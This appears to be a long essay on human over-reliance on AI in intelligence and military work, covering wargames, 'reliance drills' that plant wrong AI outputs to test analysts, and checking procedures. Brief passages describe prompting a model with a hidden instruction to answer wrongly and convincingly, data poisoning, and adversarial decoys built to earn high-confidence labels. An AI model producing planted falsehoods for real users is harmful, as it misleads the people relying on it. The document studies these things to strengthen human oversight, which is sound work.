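*Algorithmic Stability* describes a smaller experiment that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in 2023. Its 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They represented a country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups. They gave one group an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, and told the other that this was unknown.

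In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it had no group facing a rival without AI. It was also so small that it would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 50 percentage points.

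The players' discussions are more informative than their choices. Those who didn't know how good the rival's AI was worried a good deal about it and wanted more direct contact with the rival's leaders. Players in the other group worried that the rival's automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance for preparation for war, but they still strongly favoured sending it. Their concern about AI was probably sincere, but a prediction of their decision based on it would have been wrong.

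### What players say about AI advice

The clearest statement of distrust comes from an exercise on nuclear command by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sponsored by the US State Department. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that players expressed more confidence in advice from people than from machines. The researchers say the size of that gap needs further study. The British officials in the exercise by Hughes and her co-authors reacted similarly, examining AI-based findings more closely than other intelligence.

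Two exercises with similar results are some evidence that senior people are wary of AI when they know they are dealing with it. The results don't show whether these people would reject its advice in a crisis, when the human adviser may be slow or have nothing to offer, or whether their wariness is justified. Wehsener and colleagues warn that poisoned data could leave leaders unable to decide at all, because they can't tell which outputs are false.

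They also found that policymakers knew too little about AI to say how they would evaluate such a system. They are unsure whether to teach policymakers more or give them an expert to ask. If the distrust comes from unfamiliarity, it may fade as officials get used to AI, whether or not the systems have become more reliable.

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a computer game in which two AI programs, DefenseAI and OffenseAI, advise a player acting as commander. The player makes the high-level plans and has up to 30 seconds for each decision. In a closing questionnaire, players rate their trust in each program from 1 to 5. Separate ratings are a good idea because they can show whether a player who has lost trust in one program has also lost trust in the other.

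In the questionnaire, players also report whether leaving low-level control to the computer affected how much they relied on the AI. They may not be able to answer accurately, but a computer game can record every suggestion they accept, so researchers don't need to depend on their memory. The questionnaire is better suited to finding out what players wanted from the AI, with options such as the reasons for each suggestion or how many steps ahead the AI looked.

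### Whether players notice an error

A game held in November 2025 provides a little evidence on whether experienced officers notice AI errors, although the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran it to test whether an AI could convincingly play an enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norwegian waters near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. The game ran for five turns, and the NATO players made decisions by majority.

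The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged the AI's performance. They recognised Russian habits in its use of legal pretexts, deniable operations and pressure that stopped short of war. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, for example, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged video footage of the incident. In response, some NATO players wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

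They also thought the AI was too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or acted disproportionately, though the experts thought Russia's leaders sometimes would. This may be partly because its instructions penalised escalation and didn't describe Vladimir Putin's personality. Players also complained that the AI rarely explained why it had chosen one action over another, which made it hard to work out what Russia wanted.

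Wolfe concludes that the AI did well at creating the hard choices a human red team would create. But no human red team played the same scenario, so the AI can only be compared with what the judges expected. The judges assessed whether the AI was a believable opponent. An AI can be believable in that role and still give poor advice, and the attachés never had to decide whether to act on its advice.

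The AI did make factual mistakes in front of them. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited the 1974 SOLAS Convention, a treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out during the game that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. In another turn, the AI offered Poland favourable terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, although Russia exports none to Poland. Wolfe doesn't say who noticed this mistake or when.

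Both mistakes had already got past a gamemaster, who was supposed to look for obvious errors and factual impossibilities. The check was meant to be light, but a busy supervisor gives an analyst's report the same kind of check. The false treaty reference looked fine to a general reader. Someone who knew the treaty caught it, but an agency can't count on having such a person available.

This evidence doesn't show how often officers notice errors. Wolfe doesn't report how many false statements the AI made, and the players knew from the start that they were facing an AI. Their reactions are also hard to interpret because the AI played an opponent. Wolfe lists the treaty error among the AI's weaknesses but elsewhere praises the AI for inventing a legal justification, apparently the same claim, that forced the NATO side to debate how to respond. States do make false legal claims, so a player who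 heard one might take it for good acting and say nothing. An analyst who got the same claim from a research tool would not have that reason to leave it unchallenged.

An error can still affect people's decisions after they notice it. In this episode, the NATO players had to decide how to answer a claim that had no legal basis but might sound plausible to the public.

### Games with AI advisers

Peter Rautenbach argued in August 2025 that governments and research funders should pay for experimental games on AI advice now, while they can still shape policy. He described the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise as a useful example, though not an experiment. According to his European Leadership Network profile, he is using experimental wargames in his doctoral research to study how AI advice affects decisions in nuclear crises.

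Games that only compare teams with and without an AI adviser may not show whether players can tell good advice from bad. A fictional crisis often has no correct answer, and Lamparth and colleagues designed their game so that no option was best. If a team rejects the AI's advice to hold fire, the organisers can't score that as either a mistake or a reasonable choice. Advice about facts, such as the report of an empty airfield in the border game, is easier to score.

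## Testing analysts with planted errors

People in a wargame know they are playing, and most analysts will never take part in one. An agency can also test analysts at their own desks by putting a wrong AI output among the right ones and seeing whether anyone notices.

Planting errors is a way to red-team people instead of a model. A red team that attacks a language model succeeds when the model produces something false or harmful. A red team that tests people starts with the false output and checks whether the analyst or her supervisor stops it. The two tests can give opposite results, because a model that errs once in a thousand answers can still do damage in an office where nobody opens the sources, while a much worse model may do little harm where everybody does.

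### The reliance drill

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a standard form for such tests in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a reliance drill, testers deliberately make an AI system's output worse to see whether its user still follows it. The paper calls users over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve more effectively on their own.

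This definition of over-reliance is narrower than counting every wrong output a user follows. An analyst who can't read Farsi and accepts a mistranslation isn't over-reliant in this sense, because without the tool she would have had no translation. Her report would still be wrong, but she needs a linguist, because telling her to be more careful wouldn't help.

Testers can plant an error by editing an output by hand or by giving the model a hidden instruction to answer wrongly and convincingly. Hunter and colleagues tried the second method on GPT-4o Mini with an exam question about a patient's heart sounds. The model usually gave the right diagnosis, a hole in the heart, but with the instruction it chose a narrowed valve and added a plausible reason. Hidden instructions save time when a drill needs many errors, but an intelligence team should probably edit by hand, because the testers then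 know exactly which words are false.

The first of the proposal's five steps is to choose the error. If a careful person would make no mistakes and even a small one would ruin the work, planting a small error is enough for the test. If speed matters too, the organisation has to decide how inaccurate a quick AI answer can be before a slower human answer is better, and plant errors at least that bad. If nobody can set that threshold, testers can plant errors of different sizes. Missing a blatant error is better evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one.

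Next, the testers assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work shows people's habits most realistically, but somebody might act on the planted error. Testers should be least confident that they can stop a drill in time when people are rushed, decisions are irreversible and there are few safeguards. A hospital manager might avoid running drills during emergencies, or let doctors suspend them.

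After the drill, the testers check whether anyone acted on the false advice and repair any damage. They also look for side effects, such as staff becoming anxious or switching to chatbots that the organisation doesn't monitor. The last step is to correct the people who failed, starting with a simple warning. Those who keep failing might take a course, and if many people fail, the organisation should change how it works.

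Hunter and colleagues illustrate the steps with doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in 1,000 would contain a small but important medical error, and the email software would stop the doctor from sending that draft.

### A wrong date in a summary

Suppose an intelligence team is writing a background paper on whether a country is refilling a missile depot, and an AI tool summarises the reports. One report, from a human source in March 2024, describes missile canisters arriving by rail. The testers change the year to 2026 in the summary that one analyst sees, but leave the report itself unchanged. The error matters because it makes old news look like evidence of a current build-up, and the analyst can catch it by reading the top line of the report.

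Before the drill, the testers should ask a few other analysts to answer the same question from the reports alone. If nearly all of them get the date right, an analyst who repeats the wrong one has probably done worse with the tool than she would have without it. If many get it wrong, the testers need a different error, because with this one they would mostly be testing whether analysts misread dates.

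The analyst should notice the planted error first, since she has both the summary and the report. Her supervisor should notice it next if the paper's main judgement depends on the date. The paper's eventual readers would have little chance of noticing it.

| What happens | Analyst | Team |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the report, corrects the date and reports the error | Pass | Pass |
| She corrects the date but tells nobody | Partial pass, since colleagues may get the same error | Partial pass |
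| She drops the sentence without opening the report | No pass, since she hasn't found the error | No pass |
| She uses the wrong date and her supervisor catches it | Fail | Pass |
| Neither of them notices | Fail | Fail |

Dropping the sentence keeps the error out of the paper, but an analyst who does this may do the same to a correct sentence.

The false summary should appear only on the analyst's screen, and the software should block the release of any draft that contains the wrong date. The drill ends when she reports the error or her supervisor finishes reviewing the draft, and no later than that evening. A tester then tells both of them what was false and restores the correct summary. The tester also searches drafts, notes and messages for the wrong date, and asks the analyst whom she has told about it, because a search won't find what she said in conversation.

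A background paper is like the doctors' emails, because nobody is likely to act on it within hours and software can hold it back. In Hunter and colleagues' more dangerous military example, operators watch for threats with an AI system that combines satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance. The researchers would test these operators only in a dedicated training environment. An agency could sensibly divide its tests the same way, running live drills on slow background work and using training copies for warning and targeting.

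Hunter and colleagues apply the rule that errors should be planted only in training most firmly to nuclear command, where they consider it extremely dangerous for an AI system ever to mislead its user. A tester who plants a false warning must be certain of withdrawing it before anyone acts, and officers may have only minutes to make an irreversible decision. In 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens by accident, and aircraft took off in response. Live drills would also teach officers that a warning on the real system might be a test, so they might hesitate over a genuine one. Training is less realistic because people expect trouble. For military operators, Hunter and colleagues suggest long sessions, which would test whether people stay alert as they must on a real watch.

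### Why a drill needs correct outputs too

An analyst who rejects everything the AI produces will pass every drill that consists only of errors. Suppose a test contains 20 planted errors and 20 verified correct outputs. One analyst flags 16 errors and 2 correct outputs, while another flags 19 errors and 17 correct outputs. A test with only the errors would rank the second analyst higher, at 95% against 80%, even though she flagged nearly everything and can barely tell a wrong output from a right one. Her sensitivity (d′) is about 0.6, while the first analyst's is about 2.1.

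As in the border game, some of the correct outputs should look wrong. Otherwise analysts would learn from the drills to reject surprises, which are often the most valuable intelligence. In the depot case, another summary could correctly state that a report about a railway line the team believed was closed dates from last week.

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that under-reliance also matters and call for a single measure of over-reliance and under-reliance. Their basic drill doesn't include such a measure, since users pass by rejecting the planted mistakes.

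### Results from simulated phishing

Hunter and colleagues published their proposal without testing it. They outline a trial with at least 150 medical students, who would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, one would have AI advice, and one would have the same advice with one or two planted errors and feedback on them. Such a trial could show whether the planted errors and feedback change people's behaviour for the rest of the hour, but not whether people still check the AI's advice months later.

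Researchers have already given wrong AI advice to people with relevant training, including West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) and doctors (Srinivasan and Thomason). But both groups knew they were in a study, so they could behave quite differently on an ordinary working day.

Simulated phishing gives better evidence on unannounced tests. Phishing emails are designed to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and many employers send harmless imitations to see who falls for them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of such tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each employee received one email a month and failed by clicking its link. The hospital randomly assigned people to a control group, who saw only an error page when they clicked, or to one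 of four groups who saw different training pages.

In the hospital's phishing tests, trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about an Outlook password, but 30.8% did so in one about vacation policy. The hospital could have made its training look very effective by sending the vacation email first and the password email months later. An agency that tests analysts with planted errors could mislead itself in the same way, especially if the managers who choose the errors also want good results. It should rate the errors for difficulty beforehand and give the same ones to comparable groups.

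A single result is also weak evidence about an individual. In the first month 9.7% of employees failed, but by the eighth month 56% had failed at least once. Hundreds of people who had avoided seven emails fell for the eighth. If all employees had been equally easy to fool, roughly 64% would have failed at least once and about 6% at least three times, compared with the actual 56% and 9.8%. Some people were therefore more easily fooled than others, but luck and the choice of email explain much of who failed.

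The training pages may have helped so little because people hardly looked at them. People closed them immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the page, and completed only 24% of the sessions. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with 14,000 corporate employees in which people who received such training later failed more often than those who didn't.

Reliance drills might teach people more than phishing training does. Checking sources is part of an analyst's job, while avoiding phishing distracts nurses from theirs, and a colleague who explains the error is harder to ignore than a web page. There is little evidence yet for either advantage. A small effect would also be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,700 people per group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, and few intelligence agencies could spare that many analysts.

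### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Many airports use a closer equivalent called threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately whether she caught it. Under European Union rules, if a screener's detection rate falls below a minimum, many airports don't let her work again until she has retrained and passed a test.

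Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. The researchers then had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of them for realism. Of those, 34% looked unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object badly or because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Images looked unrealistic 65% of the time when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of the time when it was inside a bag.

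Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how often screeners would catch a real threat. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on planted images also do better on certification tests. Planted errors in text may have similar giveaways. If a tester types "14/03/2026" into a summary whose other dates spell out the month, the analyst may notice the format without checking the date. Testers should see whether people outside the team can pick out the altered summaries without opening any sources, and should rewrite any that those people identify.

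Scores are useful only if somebody receives them. GAO found that US airports were not sending all their planted-image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited the use that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US passengers, could make of them to improve training. According to another GAO report, the TSA found deficiencies in its own process for covertly testing checkpoints in 2015, and two years later inspectors running covert tests found deficiencies in screeners' performance. An agency that starts testing its analysts should likewise expect some early results to reflect flaws in the test more than the analysts' performance.

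### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, and this shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

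Planting errors makes them more common than in normal work, so drills can overstate how many errors an analyst catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one output in ten is wrong during a week of drills, and an analyst flags 84% of the wrong outputs and 16% of the right ones. In normal work, only one in 200 is wrong. She can still tell wrong outputs from right ones equally well (d′ = 2 in both cases), but she now wants more evidence before flagging one. If she flags only 2% of right outputs, she will catch only 50% of wrong ones. The agency would report a pass rate of 84%, although she misses half the errors in normal work.

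The gap between test and reality may be even larger at airports. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with the 12% for planted images at the European airport. The two figures come from different tests and probably different places, so rarity can't fully explain the difference.

Reading a summary differs from searching a picture, and the effect may be weaker in intelligence work. Caruso and colleagues found a smaller shift when people weren't told after each answer whether they were right, and analysts seldom find out quickly. But drills with immediate feedback could strengthen the shift if most of the feedback confirms that the output was sound.

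An agency can limit the distortion by planting errors rarely, as in the doctors' one email in 1,000. An analyst who reads 20 AI outputs on each of 220 working days would then see about four planted errors a year, which is far too few to judge her by. Someone who catches 90% of errors would have a one-in-three chance of missing at least one of the four. A team of 25 would see about 110, enough to estimate the team's overall rate to within about nine percentage points. The agency should therefore report results for teams and avoid ranking individuals.

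Planted errors might also make people more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched displays of letters for a T that appeared 10% of the time. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added displays that always contained a T and afterwards showed the students where it was. Spreading the added displays through the session worked about as well as grouping them in the middle.

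In a further experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. The benefit depended on how often the planted letter matched the real one, and was small for a letter that was never planted. By analogy, a team drilled only on dates may get better at catching wrong dates but remain just as likely to miss a mistranslated name. Becker and colleagues used simple letters, so their results don't show whether more varied planted targets would help with a whole category, such as weapons.

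Threat detection reportedly rose at airports that adopted planted images, compared with airports that had not. This is encouraging, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and the detailed performance data are classified. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting planted cases detected no more cancers than having two people read each scan.

A drill that plants errors at a steady rate all year measures how vigilant analysts are while it runs, at least for errors like the planted ones. A one-week drill can't provide an estimate of their vigilance in the other 51 weeks.

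### Deceiving staff

The most common worry about drills is that they damage morale. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may become anxious if they could be tricked at any moment. Research on phishing tests is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed the tests as a chance to learn, but also cite studies that found the tests left employees stressed, tired and less confident in their own ability. The employees who welcomed the tests had volunteered to be interviewed, so they may have been more favorable to the tests than average.

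An agency can tell analysts that it plants errors without telling them when. UC San Diego Health's employees knew that simulated phishing took place, but not when, and the hospital assured them that the results would not affect their employment. Their only explanation afterwards was the training page. Analysts should have at least the same assurance, and a proper explanation after each test. Punishing them would be especially unfair because a single failure depends so much on luck.

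Damage to trust in management is harder to repair. Ho and colleagues measured clicks, so their results can't show whether employees thought less of their managers. The university's ethics board decided that the analysis was not human-subjects research, because the data already existed and were anonymous. That decision covers the researchers' use of the data, not whether an employer should deceive its staff. Deception is easiest to justify when the stakes are high and an open test couldn't provide the same information. An agency can use an announced test to learn whether analysts are able to spot a wrong date, but it needs a secret test to learn whether they check for one unprompted.

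Analysts also depend on their managers to tell them when a feed is sound, and a manager who sometimes plants false outputs will find it harder to reassure them. It would help if managers promised that anyone who reports an error will learn within minutes whether it was planted. Without that promise, an analyst who finds real tampering might assume it is another drill and not report it.

Drills could also make people rely too little on the AI. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but also led them to report more targets that weren't there. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, probably because their target, a T, is hard to mistake for anything else. Wrong AI outputs are rarely so clear-cut. Hunter and colleagues would use the explanation after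 each drill to remind people that the AI is also often right. The agency can use verified correct outputs to check whether that works. If analysts flag more of them from one month to the next, the testers should plant fewer errors.

People may also avoid the drills by using an unmonitored chatbot, and drills that feel like traps make this more tempting. This is risky for doctors, and for analysts with secret material it could be a serious security breach.

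The last objection is that false data may leak. Changing only what one person sees is much safer than planting a false document in a database, where other tools could retrieve it. But the analyst may still repeat the false date in a meeting before anyone can correct it. If the testers can't trace everyone who heard it, they should send the correction to the whole team, even though this spoils the drill for anyone who hasn't yet taken it.

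## Procedures for working with AI that may be wrong

A reliance drill may show that analysts repeat wrong dates from AI summaries, but the agency still has to give them a better way of working. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that some remedies get users to consider the evidence themselves, while others help them understand how reliable the system is. The difference matters when an adversary may have tampered with the data, because what an analyst knows about the tool's reliability may no longer be true, and she then needs evidence that the adversary hasn't reached.

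### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The analyst writes down her own answer and how sure she is of it before she reads the AI's. This should stop a wrong output from biasing how she reads the evidence, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

The evidence is fairly good for decisions with a few possible answers. Ashktorab and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and others that tried three ways of making people think harder: deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation, waiting for it, and choosing whether to see it. These reduced over-reliance more than the AI's explanations did, but users rated the most effective versions lowest.

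Results for written work are less encouraging. In a study by Ashktorab and colleagues, 34 participants each answered eight personnel questions with an AI draft and a reference document available. Half of the drafts contained invented facts. One group had to write their own answers first on half of the tasks. The researchers scored each answer on six yes-or-no questions about its quality, and the average fell from 5.77 with sound drafts to 4.34 with drafts containing invented facts. Writing first did not measurably reduce that drop, but the group had only about 11 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

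The same group may have compensated for the extra effort by using the AI's text more often on tasks where they didn't have to write first. They used it in 61% of those answers, compared with 42% in a group that had a different aid. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is a reason to watch what analysts do on tasks that a procedure doesn't cover.

Answering both before and after seeing the AI's output takes time. People also tend to hold on to their first answer, so they may reject correct outputs more often. An analyst can't form a first answer about a document in a language she doesn't read. It makes sense to keep the procedure for the one or two judgements that a commander might act on. The analyst's first answer also has to come from evidence outside the tool's data. If she and the tool both rely on the same altered photograph, they will probably agree and both be wrong.

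### Tracing each claim to its source

The analyst opens the source document for a claim made by the AI tool and notes whether the document states the claim, only supports it or doesn't mention it. This should catch fabricated details, misreadings and old reports that the tool presents as new.

Ashktorab and colleagues' participants could easily check the AI's draft against the reference document, which averaged only about 555 words, and the instructions told them to do so. They used the AI's text in 92% of tasks where it was sound and 13% of tasks where it was invented. They distinguished the two well, but 12 of the 34 people still used invented text at least once. An analyst with a dozen long reports and a deadline would probably miss more.

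The researchers also tested two aids to checking. One made people read the document before they saw the rest of the task, and the other highlighted the passages most similar to the AI's draft. Neither measurably reduced the harm from invented text. One participant complained that the highlighting nearly always missed the part of the document with the answer.

Checking also has to take little effort. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations when verifying them took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link to the exact sentence should therefore help more than a link to a 60-page report. If a paper contains 30 claims and each takes four minutes to trace, checking them all takes two hours, but checking only the five that support its main judgement takes 20 minutes.

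Tracing won't expose a planted document, so the analyst also has to look at its provenance, the record of where it came from and who has changed it.

### Checking through a separate channel

To detect a planted or altered source, the analyst needs a channel that doesn't use the AI's data, such as a patrol, a human source or a different kind of sensor. A second tool on the same feed would only add false corroboration. In 1979, officers used data directly from the sensors to recognise that NORAD's missile warning was false. That case and the probability calculations strongly support using separate channels, but experiments on how people use them are lacking.

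*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests a display that shows users an AI's evaluation of photographs separately from its evaluation of written specifications, so they can see when the two conflict. An analyst could use such a display to find outputs worth checking. But if an adversary has altered both the photographs and the specifications, the two evaluations may agree and still be false.

The agency can't separately check every output, so it has to choose which ones to check. Random spot checks work well against widespread corruption. If a fifth of a tool's outputs are false, 11 random checks have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. But if an adversary has altered only the ten photographs of one airfield in a set of 1,000 photographs, the agency would have to check about 206 at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one altered photograph. It would do better to send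 a patrol to whichever airfield matters most to the decision, even if the tool's output about that airfield seems certain.

### Confidence scores

Many tools show a confidence score for each output, so that users can accept those with high scores and check the rest. This works well only if the scores match how often the tool is right.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when the scores mislead. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. The label fitted the suggestion on eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or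 low confidence in a wrong one), was the wrong way round on seven, and was medium on five.

The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) when the label fitted, and by 2 points (0 to 4) when the label was reversed. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

Misleading confidence labels caused errors in both directions. The researchers measured automation bias as the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice to how often they kept it. This ratio rose from 0.14 with fitting labels to 0.46 with misleading ones, but it stayed below 1, so most people still kept the right answer. The ratio for rejecting correct advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29, so most people whose first answer was wrong refused correct advice when the label showed low confidence. In this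 experiment, low confidence labels on correct outputs seem to have been more of a problem than high confidence labels on wrong ones.

The labels were also a poor guide overall. Excluding the medium ones, they fitted in 8 of 15 cases, hardly better than chance, yet they influenced participants' answers. Participants also rated the AI's help as more useful when it showed high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it showed low confidence (1.87). Ratings differed much less between fitting and misleading labels (2.21 and 2.09). An agency that chooses tools by how useful analysts find them may therefore favour one that expresses high confidence.

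Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which making an AI look more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. Exaggerating confidence could plausibly help when people give good advice too little weight, but it would be dangerous if the tool's data might be false.

A tool's confidence scores can stop matching its accuracy when conditions change. Suppose a tool labels 100 photographs, 80 with high confidence and 20 with low. An analyst has time to check only 20, so she checks the low-confidence ones. In familiar conditions, 4 of the 80 high-confidence labels and 8 of the 20 low-confidence labels are wrong. When it snows, the tool makes more mistakes, but its confidence scores don't drop.

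| Conditions | Wrong, high confidence (of 80) | Wrong, low confidence (of 20) | Errors found by checking the low ones | Errors expected from 20 random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 8 | 8 of 12 | 2.4 of 12 |
| Snow | 24 | 8 | 8 of 32 | 6.4 of 32 |

Before the snow, she finds more than three times as many errors by using the scores as she would by choosing photographs at random, but afterwards the scores hardly help. She can't tell this from her screen, which still shows 80 high scores and 20 low ones, or from the number of errors she finds, which is still eight.

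An attacker can do more damage than snow by designing decoys that the tool labels with high confidence, because analysts who rely on confidence scores don't check those labels. The scores can save a lot of time under conditions that testers have covered, but analysts should still check some high-confidence outputs, starting with those an adversary would want them to believe.

### Pauses and questions

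Some tools slow users down or ask them to reflect before they accept an answer. This should prevent hasty acceptance, but the evidence is mixed.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six aids in an experiment with 108 people, 18 for each aid. Participants answered each of 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of the aids.

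The second round showed that people needed help working with the AI. When the AI was wrong, people whose first answer was right changed to a wrong one in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, people whose first answer was wrong corrected it in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Wrong AI answers were therefore about as likely to mislead people as right ones were to correct them. People's accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, although the AI alone was right 78% of the time.

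| Aid | Effect on accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|
| AI's confidence shown | Improved (p = 0.004) |
| Chart of past performance by user and AI | Possible improvement (p = 0.092) |
| Questions put by the AI | No significant improvement (p = 0.302) |
| User states own confidence | No significant improvement (p = 0.674) |
| Text or visual explanation | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the paper credits an improvement to text explanations in one place and to visual ones in another. A high p-value in a group of 18 doesn't show that an aid is useless. The researchers think the AI's questions may have overloaded people. But *First Impressions* (2026), a study of where to place AI summaries, cites other research on diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The quality of the questions may matter more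 than whether the tool asks any.

A pause alone may sometimes be enough to reduce over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds before answering whenever they had rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The participants were all laypeople answering science questions. An analyst who reads 200 outputs a day would lose 33 minutes if the tool paused on every one, and she would probably start doing something else during the pauses.

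### Aids that respond to the user's trust

A tool can also change its behaviour when the user seems to trust it too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason tested such a tool on laypeople, with 30 in each group, and on doctors, with 20.

| User's trust | What the AI added | Error it was meant to reduce | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 out of 10 | Reasons for its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
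| Above 8 out of 10 | Reasons against its answer | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

These gains apply to moments when trust was low or high, not to the whole session. Giving reasons every time worked less well, and doctors who always saw reasons in the AI's favour became less accurate. People may stop reading a message that never changes.

The researchers then replaced the scripted AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on 60 laypeople. When trust was very low or very high, accuracy was 67.8% with the added reasons and 58.4% without them. With the reasons, low-trust users rejected 44% of correct answers instead of 65%, and high-trust users accepted 42% of wrong ones instead of 56%.

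Such an aid would be hard to build for analysts, because the experiments depended on a trust rating and immediate feedback after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from what had happened in the session, but their best estimate correlated only moderately (0.51) with people's ratings. The aid would also work against users who rightly distrusted a compromised tool.

### Competing hypotheses and devil's advocacy

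Intelligence agencies had techniques for challenging conclusions long before chatbots existed. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies. This should stop her from looking only for evidence that supports her first idea or the AI's.

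Suppose two AI tools that read the same satellite imagery find no aircraft at an airfield, but fuel trucks keep arriving.

| Evidence | Airfield is empty | Aircraft present, imagery sound | Aircraft present, imagery false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition tool finds no aircraft | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Change-detection tool finds that the aircraft left | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
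| Fuel trucks arrive daily | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistencies | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the analyst leaves out the third explanation, "empty" wins with one inconsistency against two because she has counted one feed twice, which is an easy mistake when working through the evidence item by item. If she includes the third explanation, she can see that neither tool's output helps to tell an empty airfield from false imagery. But false imagery then has the fewest inconsistencies, as it would in almost any table, because a clever enough deception is consistent with any evidence. Counting inconsistencies leaves out how likely such a deception was to begin with.

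Dhami and colleagues note that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others. ACH is most useful here for finding out which evidence she needs, such as a patrol report. She shouldn't use the count to estimate a probability.

Trials on analysts give little support to the belief that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) improves judgement. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH and used it with colleagues who had done neither. The ACH group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that, among the 50 analysts in that experiment, the ACH group was less likely to use relevant base rates (how common each possibility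 was to begin with). Both papers rest on the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

That experiment used numerical evidence that participants could assume was accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to working with doubtful data. ACH again showed no advantage over using no technique. Neither experiment involved AI outputs. Both tested probability estimates, so ACH might still help analysts notice a missing explanation.

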